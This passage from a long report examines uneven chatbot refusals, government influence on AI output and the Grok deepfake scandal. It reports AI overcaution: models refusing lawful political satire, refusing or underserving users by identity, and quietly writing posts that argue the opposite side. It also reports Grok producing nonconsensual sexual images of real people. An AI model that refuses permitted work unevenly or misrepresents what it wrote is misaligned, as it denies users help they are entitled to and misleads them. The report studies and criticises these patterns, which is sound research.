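Some refusals referred to real laws. Gemini 3 Pro refused a request for a flyer against the king of Thailand, replying that it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which forbid insulting a monarch. DeepSeek-V3 cited possible violations of Saudi law. These explanations are more plausible than the invented policy but no better as evidence of why the model refused, because a model that has learned to refuse can also produce a suitable-sounding reason.

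### What the test left out

The Board sent every prompt in English, so it could not learn how the models treat people who write in other languages, such as Thai or Turkish. It reached the models through Google and Microsoft cloud services and switched off the optional safety filters. It therefore tested only the models themselves, and an app built on one of them could refuse more often. The Board also gave every model a standing instruction to follow the user's instructions exactly. Few products would include this instruction, and it may have reduced refusals.

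Companies have since released newer models, so the rates for individual models are mainly of historical interest. The Board says it did not aim to reach firm conclusions about any particular version. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust and made one of the ten models, Llama, but had no role in the research. Llama's results suggest that the Board did not favor it.

The 20-point gap is real for these ten places, but the test's design does not isolate how much of it is due to speech laws, because the restrictive and permissive groups also differ in other ways. Three of the five restrictive states are monarchies, compared with two of the five permissive ones, and the permissive group contains the two countries that probably supply the most English-language political satire.

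### The Future of Free Speech's tests

An October 2025 study from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, tested whether eight models would argue for controversial positions (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama et al., 2025). Each model received the same 64 prompts about subjects such as transgender athletes, reparations for racism and the war in Ukraine. Of these prompts, 24 asked for the arguments that people use for a position, and the other 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one.

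The researchers also gave each model a score for its "free-speech culture". The table compares that score with the share of prompts each model accepted and, where available, the same company's result from February 2024:

| Model | Prompts accepted, 2025 | Company's result, 2024 | Overall score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | not tested | 65.2% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 95% | not tested | 57.9% |
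| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 95% | not tested | 45.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 91% | 46% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 71% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 80% | not tested | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 73% | 36% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 53% | not tested | 21.9% |

Most refusals concerned the Facebook posts. Claude Sonnet 4 explained the arguments for every position but wrote only 58 percent of the posts. Treating posts more strictly than explanations makes some sense, since posts are ready to publish, but refusing them protects very little because a user who can get the arguments can easily turn them into a post.

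In a 2024 study, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama tested five chatbots with 28 prompts, of which the chatbots refused 41 percent on average. They also compared responses to prompts on opposing sides of each dispute. Four of the five chatbots wrote a post supporting transgender women's participation in women's tournaments but refused to write one against it. Four argued against banning abortion but would not argue for a ban. Three would write that covid did not leak from a Chinese laboratory but not that it did. Each prompt was tried only once, so any single case could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why nearly all of them lean in the same direction.

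For the three companies in both studies, the average acceptance rate rose from 51 to 81 percent. The prompts differed, so easier questions could explain part of the rise. A change in the types of request probably doesn't explain it, because requests for Facebook posts made up about the same share of the prompts in both years. Anthropic's rise is the most convincing, since its 2024 chatbot refused all 18 requests for posts.

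The smaller differences between models mean much less. GPT-5 accepted 51 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 47, but the researchers tried each prompt only once on each model. They also chose the topics by agreement among themselves and tested only in English.

A high acceptance rate can also hide uneven treatment. Llama 4 accepted 95 percent of these prompts, yet Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 percent of the Board's requests to criticise restrictive governments. Questions about abortion or reparations would rarely have revealed those refusals.

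### What the ranking counts

The overall score comes from 27 questions worth up to 66 points, and only 16 of those points depend on the prompts. Another 16 are for a company's terms and policies, 10 for helping users, for example through language support and AI literacy programmes, and 8 for information about training. Stated commitments to free speech and transparency towards users are worth 6 each, and the openness of the model is worth 4.

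Mistral AI ranked sixth, although its model answered as many prompts as Meta's, because the company scored nothing for stated commitments, training or openness. Readers who only want to know which chatbot refuses least can use the acceptance rates instead of the ranking.

The refusals decided the order at the top, since Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 would have tied at 27 out of 50 without the points for prompts. Grok also gained from having few rules. The researchers criticised the other companies' policies on hate speech and disinformation as vague, whereas xAI had none. xAI scored 11 of the 16 points for terms and policies, and the next best, Anthropic, scored 7. This scoring is a reasonable measure of users' freedom, but not of how well a company writes its rules.

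### Answers that change sides

A model can also fail a request without refusing it, by writing a post that argues the opposite of what the user wanted. Greene and Shapiro tested for this in a companion chapter to Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025). They used software to turn 50 recent headlines from American news sites into 264 questions. They then asked GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V3 to answer each question both yes and no, and to write a social media post for each side.

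None of the models refused outright, but when asked for a post arguing for "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote one arguing for "yes" 22 percent of the time. Gemini and Grok rarely switched sides. A test that searched only for phrases such as "I can't" would have found no refusals by any of the four models.

Greene and Shapiro think the companies' design choices caused the differences, because large commercial models probably learn from similar data. That is plausible for some topics, such as DeepSeek's refusal to write that China was destabilising the Middle East. But the prompt was rather complicated. It told the model to find arguments for one answer, then write a post that did not directly answer the question. Some of the reversed posts may be mistakes, such as those defending safety at public events when the model should have argued against making it a priority. Requesting the same posts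 with a simpler prompt would help show whether the models misunderstood the task or were reluctant to do it.

### Refusals that depend on the user

A paired test can also keep the request fixed and change what the user reveals about themselves. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) did this in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* with GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. They had the model write five short introductions for each kind of user they tested, and followed each introduction with a sensitive request. The experiment used more than 225,000 requests.

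GPT-3.5 was more willing to argue for positions that the user already seemed to hold. It refused 44 percent of conservative requests from users who had introduced themselves as conservatives, and 76 percent of the same requests from users who had introduced themselves as liberals. It refused 68 percent of liberal requests from conservatives and 40 percent from liberals. A conservative student preparing the liberal side of a debate would therefore have been more likely to be refused than a liberal student.

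The model also refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans, by 5 to 10 percentage points depending on the kind of request. It tended to treat fans of football teams with conservative supporters more like conservatives.

When users asked for forbidden information, such as how to cheat on a test, GPT-3.5 refused women more often than men and Asian Americans more often than other groups. This finding is weaker than the political one because Li and colleagues also found significant differences in refusal rates for these requests between two sets of introductions for Black users, and between two sets for white users. Some of the gap between groups may therefore come from incidental details in the introductions. The rates would also be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 had refused for some users and answered for others.

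Another 2024 study, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found that Claude withheld information more often from users who appeared to have less education. This may be a more serious problem than bias between fans of different football teams, because these users may have fewer other places to find an answer.

Later experiments suggest that such effects depend heavily on the model. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models by telling them to answer as people of different races, religions, genders and disabilities. When the task was to judge whether a text was offensive, the older Llama2-13B refused 87 percent of the time and the newer Llama3.2-3B 0.1 percent. Newer models did not always refuse less, since Google's Gemma2-9B refused 13 percent of these requests and the earlier Gemma-7B almost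 none. The researchers concluded that earlier work had overestimated the effect of identity compared with the choice of model and task.

The identities Black and white led to the most refusals, at 14.7 and 12.3 percent on average, compared with between 4 and 5 percent for man and woman. Since mentioning white people had nearly the same effect as mentioning Black people, many of these models may have been reacting to any mention of race. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives an example of this kind of mistake, in which Llama-3-8B responded to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" by refusing to say anything discriminatory.

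Even so, the effect can be large in a particular model. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), models answered a survey about abortion stigma as 627 different people. Llama-3.1-8B refused for 8 to 10 percent of them in each of three rounds, and no other model refused. It failed to answer at least once for 8.1 percent of the white people and 75 percent of those whose race was "Other". Refusals were also more common for young and religious people, and some refusals mentioned minors, so race may not account for the whole difference. A researcher simulating a survey with this model would have lost many of the people the survey was meant to study.

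*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the 2024 experiment. It tested whether two open-weight models would complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics after a user had introduced himself as a Black, white or Singaporean sales executive. Google's Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse the Black user than the white one, and 1.8 points less likely to refuse the Singaporean. Alibaba's Qwen 3 never refused.

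This result depends on the definition of refusal. Haq and Saldías checked 504 labels by hand and found that their software applied their definition very accurately, but that definition included evasions such as asking the user for the full prompt. Only 38 of the 1,743 replies counted as refusals were outright ones, and the white user received the most of these, 15. Asking for the rest of an unfinished sentence is reasonable, but Gemma did so far more often when the user said he was Black, which wastes that user's time even if nobody would call it censorship.

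Some paired tests vary the group a prompt attacks instead of the person making the request. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more willing to produce abuse about some groups than others. Models should refuse all such prompts, so they can treat a group unfairly by refusing too rarely as well as too often.

The newer experiments mostly use small open-weight models, so they are poor evidence about today's leading commercial chatbots. But uneven refusals have become a more practical concern since 2024, because chatbots can now remember details from earlier conversations. A user's religion or politics could affect an answer weeks after they mentioned it.

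### Why refusals are uneven

Uneven refusals could come from the training data, safety tuning (the later training that teaches a model what to refuse), a deliberate rule, or all three. The Oversight Board thinks a mixture is likely.

Training data could produce the gap without anyone intending it. Text about the king of Thailand often mentions arrests for insulting him, while text about Donald Trump is full of insults that led to no arrests. A model could learn to associate the king with danger and Trump with comedy. A study published in *Nature* in May 2026 supports the general idea. It found that government-influenced text in other languages can affect the answers of American models, according to *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026). The researchers found no evidence that governments had done this on purpose. The study examined the content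 of answers in different languages, so it can't directly explain why a model refuses a request in English.

Differences between the models suggest that training data is not the whole explanation. Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most of those about restrictive states. Both companies probably trained on much of the same public text, so the later training seems to matter. If people or models reward refusals during that training whenever a request might endanger someone, the finished model could also refuse requests containing a name that its training data links, even faintly, with danger.

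A deliberate rule protecting particular rulers is the least likely explanation for the American models. A rule against criticising all heads of state would have stopped the flyers about Trump, and Meta had no obvious reason to write a rule that protected Xi Jinping and the kings of Thailand and Cambodia but not the president of Turkey. A company may still have given in to government pressure without saying so. The Associated Press asked several AI companies about the Board's study in July and received no immediate reply.

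The following tests would help to separate the causes:

| Test | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Compare an open-weight model before and after safety tuning | A gap that appears only afterwards comes from the tuning |
| Invent a country and vary its speech law in the prompt | Refusals that follow the invented law do not depend on text about a real leader |
| Move the protest from Bangkok to Brisbane | Fewer refusals would suggest that the location matters more than the king |
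| Reword each prompt many times | Refusals that survive every rewording suggest a rule or strong tuning, and scattered ones a weak association |
| Read the developer's instructions to graders and its record of government requests | Only these could directly reveal a deliberate rule |

Outsiders can do the middle three now. The first is harder because an untuned model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the tester would have to measure how readily it continues a piece of critical text. The last needs the developer's cooperation.

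In a later summary, the Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* argues that the pattern is worrying "no matter the causes". That is true for the user, who doesn't get the flyer either way. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, goes further and calls it censorship, a word that usually implies someone made a decision. A developer needs to know the cause because it determines the fix. The developer can withdraw a bad rule in a day, but correcting a learned association may require new training examples and another round of tests.

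### Could the caution protect people?

The best defence of the refusals is that a flyer against the Thai king could put someone in prison. A chatbot cannot check whether the user understands the law, and other people may hand out the flyer or appear in it. The models' behaviour partly fits this concern. Most models refused flyers, which people use in public, more often than limericks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly mentioned putting people at risk.

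The Board replies that the user was in Australia, where the flyer is legal. It gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who cannot get a chatbot's help to protest about events in China or Saudi Arabia. Refusing such requests in every country extends a government's speech law to people who have never lived under it.

But the test did not quite examine that case. A model reached through an API usually receives only the text of the request, so the models probably had no information that the query came from Australia. The flyer prompt also placed the protest in the target's country, and anyone reading "There is a protest in Thailand" would reasonably assume that the flyer was for use there. The limerick prompt mentioned no protest and gave much less cause for concern.

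The refusals did not consistently match the danger protesters would face. Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers against Erdogan and four of the five against Mohammed bin Salman, although Turkey and Saudi Arabia both enforce laws against such criticism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of the five against Taiwan's president, where a protester would face no comparable danger.

A refusal also doesn't make a determined protester safer. Someone in Bangkok who has already decided to demonstrate can write a flyer without a chatbot, and may learn nothing about the risk from a reply that just says "I can't help with that." The model could instead write the flyer and add that insulting the king is a crime in Thailand. This would warn a user in Bangkok, and someone in Brisbane could ignore it.

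## Responding to laws and government pressure

A government can limit what a chatbot or image generator produces in four ways. It can put a legal duty on the developer, attach conditions when it buys the system, pressure the company informally, or control so much published text that models trained on it reflect its views. Laws and purchasing conditions are at least written down, so people can read and challenge them.

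### China's rules on generated content

China's rules are the clearest example of a legal duty to restrict content. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes the Interim Measures that took effect on 15 August 2023. Generated content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion, endanger national security or harm "the nation's image". Before launch, any service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, 611 services had registered by November 2025.

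The regulator requires developers to screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it, then checks their work. After a campaign in 2025, it reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters for politically sensitive and pornographic material. Developers use the same methods to enforce their own content policies.

Pan and Xu measured how Chinese models answer questions about Chinese politics. They put 145 questions to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025, generally asking each question in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, events the government had censored on social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. A reply counted as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities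 arrested.

| Model, asked in Chinese | Refusals | Completely inaccurate replies |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (OpenAI's models only) |

The two groups' refusal rates differ clearly, but their error rates overlap. BaiChuan's low error rate makes it look more accurate than it is, because it refused most questions and so had fewer chances to be wrong. If the percentages are shares of all replies, BaiChuan was completely wrong on about a fifth of the questions it answered, and DeepSeek on about a third.

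Some of the errors were worse than refusals, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as "a Japanese scientist", and someone who has never heard of Liu has no reason to doubt that answer.

Training data is another possible cause besides the law. Decades of censorship have removed many events from the Chinese web, so a model trained on it may lack information about them. To test this, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. The models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply weaker or more likely to refuse questions of every kind.

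ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predates the Measures, refused least. This is consistent with the law causing refusals, but it is only one model, and its academic origins might explain the result equally well. Pan and Xu accept that their study cannot prove that the law caused the refusals. But the regulator itself has described making companies strengthen their filters, and together with the study's findings, this makes the law the most likely main cause.

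The restrictions also block harmless requests. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. A company that faces penalties for forbidden content has a strong reason to refuse requests even when the risk is small.

### Conditions on AI that the US government buys

A government can also set terms as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not favour what *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes as "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).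 Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order's definition of neutrality is not very neutral, because it gives one side's cause as its example of bias. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said that diversity policies were the order's main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). The budget office's instructions to agencies that December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), dropped the example.

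Those instructions gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. At a minimum, a vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a document such as a system card, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for details of what the filters block, the results of paired tests on political topics, and any changes the vendor made to comply with a foreign government's regulations. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

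Agencies have written unbiased AI principles into their contracts, with varying strictness. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a clause, in use since May, that bars a model's default answers from promoting or disadvantaging any party, ideology or viewpoint, though a user can still ask for a one-sided speech. The contractor must test for bias and, at its own expense, fix any that the government finds. If it doesn't, the department can withhold payment.

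The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, drafted a proposed contract clause in March 2026 that would have barred an AI system from refusing a request because of the vendor's own discretionary policies, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). This would have overridden much of a developer's content policy for government users. The June draft removed the ban but told contractors to "ensure" neutrality, where the March version had asked only for commercial efforts. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the June draft.

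The version that became mandatory on 19 October is milder. It asks for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, but the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant. Vendors can't know either, so their safest response may be to avoid anything an official might dislike. The Pentagon issued its own contract templates on 20 October.

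Enforcement has looked much weaker than the rule's wording. Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors largely assess themselves and that agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok's organisation had joined others in warning the budget office about Grok, citing responses that claimed a "white genocide" in South Africa and questioned the Holocaust death toll. As of March 2026, the government was still expanding its use of Grok. Hickok is a party to that dispute, but the examples are hard to reconcile with a rule that requires historical accuracy.

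The order does not apply to public chatbots, but it could still affect them because a developer may prefer to train one model for all its customers. The neutrality the government wants is close to the default that OpenAI and Anthropic already describe in their guidelines, so it is difficult to tell whether any later change in a public model came from the order.

### Text that a state has already shaped

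A state can influence a foreign model through the text the model learns from, without any contact with its developer. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a May 2026 *Nature* paper by Waight, Yang and colleagues, combines six studies of how this happens.

Researchers searched CulturaX, a public training dataset, for Chinese documents that share runs of five words with news the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents, a rate about 41 times that of Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was 24 percent. Commercial models had evidently learned from similar text, because when given the first half of a distinctive state media phrase, they completed it correctly 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as ordinary web phrases.

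To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 2 extra training on it. After only 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80 percent of comparisons in Chinese, where about 50 percent would have meant no effect. Other Chinese text had less effect, according to Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), so the content mattered and not just the language.

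The researchers then put the same questions about China's leaders and institutions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each had come from, and rated the Chinese one as more favourable to China in 75.3 percent of comparisons. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that when the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese it answered that "it depends on how you define 'democracy'".

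The last study covered 37 countries that each have one dominant language. Models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English where the press was less free, but the difference was small where it was freer.

Only the Llama experiment shows cause and effect, and it used an old model and a high concentration of state media. Training text would explain the pattern in commercial models, but a company's later tuning could also make a model answer differently in Chinese. The 37-country result makes tuning a less likely explanation, because few developers would have tuned their models separately for so many governments. Messing, one of the researchers, notes that the commercial tests date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models complete state media phrases at substantially higher rates, so the influence has probably not faded, although a model can memorise a phrase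 without adopting its view.

A developer can't comply with this kind of influence or refuse it, because nobody has asked for anything. Removing official news sites from the training data would help only partly, because the same phrasing passes through newspapers, apps and reposts "until it looks like part of the broader information environment", according to Brandon Stewart, another of the researchers. A paired test that changes only the language of a question is cheaper and would at least show the developer where to look for the influence.

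### Informal pressure

Informal pressure is the hardest of the four to document, because companies have little reason to announce that they gave in to it, and there is no request to find when a company acts before anyone asks. Midjourney banned images of Xi Jinping without any publicly known request from Chinese officials, and the Oversight Board could not determine why models refused more often to criticise restrictive governments.

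In the best-documented case, officials wanted more restriction and had good reason to. In January 2026 the British government and campaigners criticised X, Elon Musk's social network, over sexualised images made with Grok, its built-in chatbot. The company changed Grok within days, long before any regulator ruled on whether it had broken the law. The pressure was partly formal, because an official investigation had begun two days before the change, and the threat of a fine probably made the criticism more persuasive.

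Governments also put pressure on each other. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that the US administration is pressing European regulators to enforce their platform rules less strictly. How a law affects developers in practice may therefore depend as much on diplomacy as on its text.

### The Grok images

Users sent Grok a wave of requests to undress real people from late 2025 into early 2026. AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly.

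Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Davidson and colleagues cite a lower figure for undressed images of all kinds, so the two counts probably differ in method or period. Both figures are too large to blame on a few users who found a workaround.

Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. Vergnolle concludes that xAI had either removed its safeguards or never built them, in pursuit of speed and an edgy reputation. Other image generators already blocked nudity, so the technical problem was not new.

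xAI made its main changes to Grok on 14 January. It restricted image editing for all users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). X also said Grok would stop "undressing" real people where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform. Blocking new requests doesn't remove existing pictures, so a developer that hosts its users' images has to search those too.

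### Regulators and new laws

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. It called the company's changes "a welcome development" but continued its investigation. The UK's data protection regulator also opened an inquiry, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and complaint handling, according to Digital Policy Alert.

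The Act covers Grok's pictures partly because people shared them on a social network. According to the law firm Katten, the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if users can't interact with one another, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. A chatbot that meets these conditions might therefore not be covered even if it gives dangerous advice in private.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A risk assessment is of little use if a company can leave a product out of it, and the Commission's decision may settle whether the law allows that.

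The EU also passed a new ban, which the Commission had not proposed in its November 2025 plan to amend the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. National governments and the European Parliament each added a ban after the Grok scandal, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

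The ban on "nudification" apps agreed by EU bodies covers systems built to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also covers systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026). The second part matters more for ordinary developers, because it means that even a general image generator never intended to undress anyone needs an adequate filter to be sold in Europe.

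The Guardian's tests help illustrate a limit of the law: altering an existing picture does not count as manipulation if it exposes no more of a person's intimate parts and leaves any sexual activity unchanged. The ban would therefore probably not cover removing a woman's hijab, so a developer that wants to prevent this needs its own rule.

The United States had passed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, before the scandal. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request. It deals mainly with publishing images and much less with the tools that generate them. Britain had also passed a law in 2025 making it an offence to create such images of adults, which took effect in February 2026. That September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that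 they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate deepfakes.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law before it had enforced its existing ones. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, gave some support to that view by reporting that nine of the biggest undressing sites were still online on the ban's first day. But the new ban does fill a gap if it is enforced, because the existing duty to assess risks applies only to very large platforms and doesn't cover small sites dedicated to undressing people.

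### When a law conflicts with a developer's policy

A developer whose policy allows something that a country forbids has four options. Companies rarely explain publicly how they choose between them, so most of the evidence comes from what they do. X's January announcement is unusually explicit.

A developer can apply one country's restrictions everywhere, which is the cheapest option to run because one model and one set of filters serve all users. People in other countries then lose something their own law allows. The Chinese models that Pan and Xu tested refused political questions in English as well as Chinese, and a foreign company that builds an app on one of them may pass the restrictions on without knowing it. A worldwide ban on generating images that undress people takes almost nothing away from users, since hardly anyone has a good reason to make them. xAI's published terms now forbid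 such images without limiting the rule to particular countries.

A developer that applies a government's restriction only in that country protects users elsewhere from it. Zoom chose this approach after the Tiananmen memorials, and X promised it for Grok. The developer has to know where its users are, and some will disguise their location. It also has to put the restriction in a filter or an instruction on its own servers, because a refusal trained into a model applies in every country. This approach therefore doesn't work for models that people download and run themselves.

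The user's location is the wrong test for pictures of real people, because the harm occurs where the person pictured lives. Under a rule based only on the user's location, someone in a country with no law against digitally undressing people could still do it to a woman in London, and her neighbours could see the picture.

A developer can refuse to comply and keep offering the service. This makes most sense when the law is unclear or a court might strike it down. The developer risks fines, a national block and danger to its local staff, so a small company can rarely take that chance. Refusal can also lead to withdrawal, as in 2010, when Google stopped censoring its Chinese search engine and redirected users to its Hong Kong site.

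Withdrawing from a country keeps the developer's policy intact, but users there lose the whole service, including help with homework and recipes. Local competitors that accept the law can then replace it. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and by that autumn the rivals ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and BaiChuan had appeared. China imposed that block, but a voluntary departure would give local competitors the same opportunity.

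In the United States, the GSA's June draft of purchasing rules required vendors to report, within 30 days of winning a contract, any change they had made to a model to comply with foreign law. A developer that had trained a European or Chinese rule into its only model would have to explain this to a customer that is suspicious of foreign regulation. A separate filter for each country would be easier to describe and to leave out of the government's version.

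How a developer responds should depend mainly on the law. A ban on sexual images made without consent would pass the Article 19 test because it is reasonably clear and protects other people's rights, so a developer loses little by applying it everywhere. A ban on harming "the nation's image" would fail, and a developer that decides to obey it should do so only in that country and tell users which law requires the restriction. If a government demands false answers as well as refusals, such as a made-up biography of a dissident, withdrawing from the country is the better choice.

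## Deciding who sets the limits

The law settles only part of what a chatbot or image generator may produce. Developers currently decide the rest, such as whether it will write a crude limerick about a prime minister or draw a saint on a skateboard. Klyman found that they write their policies without input from users or outside partners. Critics of this arrangement want the policies to rely more on international human rights standards, or want the public or individual users to have more say.

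### The company

The first argument for company control is that people blame the developer when a chatbot libels a mayor or an image generator helps a stalker, so the developer should choose which risks to take. Developers also know things that outsiders don't, such as how often their filters fail and which tricks people are currently using to get around them. Midjourney adds a practical reason when it calls itself a "small team" just before saying it isn't a democracy, since a team of eleven can't put every banned word to a vote.

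A company also has its own freedom of expression, which is why a newspaper can turn down a cartoon without explaining why. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a social network's choice of posts for its main feed as protected expression. A chatbot's replies are less clearly the company's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined at that early stage to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech at all.

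The argument from responsibility is weaker than it looks, because developers use their policies to pass responsibility to users. Klyman gives the example of Meta's Llama licences, which make users protect Meta against claims by anyone harmed through their use of the model. A company that claims authority because it bears the risk shouldn't pass that risk to its users. Developers' policies also put duties on people who can't carry them out. A rule against self-harm content may deter someone who wants to spread it, but it makes little sense to hold a suicidal person responsible for what a chatbot tells them.

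Company control also lets commercial interests shape the rules. In her Techdirt article on Midjourney's ban on images of Xi Jinping, McLaughlin advises being especially suspicious of any defence of censorship that benefits the person making it. A company's self-interest is a good reason for somebody else to check a rule, but it doesn't make the rule wrong, since a ban on child abuse images protects the company too.

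### Human rights standards

The Oversight Board bases its reasoning on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which all companies are responsible for respecting human rights. Political criticism is among the most strongly protected kinds of speech in international law. Under the principles, companies should look for ways to honour that international standard when a national law conflicts with it. Their responsibility also covers harm linked to them through their business relationships, which for a developer include the firms that build apps on its model. On this reasoning, a developer should correct a model that won't help an Australian criticise the king of Thailand, even if nobody intended the refusal.

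Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also favour human rights law. They think the US First Amendment protects speech better but is impractical as a global benchmark because it covers expression that is illegal in many other democracies. They cite Irene Khan, the UN's expert on freedom of expression, who argues that a company with rules based on human rights can better resist a government that wants lawful speech removed.

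These standards were written for states, which can imprison a satirist, while a chatbot can only decline to help one. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept that it is uncertain how the standards apply to a private conversation with a machine, and they accept strict limits on specialised chatbots, such as those for customer service. A company therefore can't copy the rules for states clause by clause, but it can still answer the questions behind them, such as what harm a rule prevents and whether a narrower rule would do.

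So far companies have not needed strong answers to those questions. Seven of the eight companies in the 2025 study had rules on hate speech and disinformation, but none clearly stated the legitimate aim behind them. The researchers nevertheless credited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with identifying the least intrusive measure, mainly because they had reported efforts to reduce needless refusals. That is generous, since reducing refusals in general doesn't show that any particular rule is necessary.

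Meta lets the Oversight Board overrule its decisions on individual posts, but no developer appears to have given an outside body the same power over a model's refusals. As of July 2026, no company besides Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the Board, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

### The public

Anthropic tried a direct form of public control in 2023. Working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, it asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online tool that lets people write short statements and vote on one another's. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, then trained one model on it and another on the company's own constitution.

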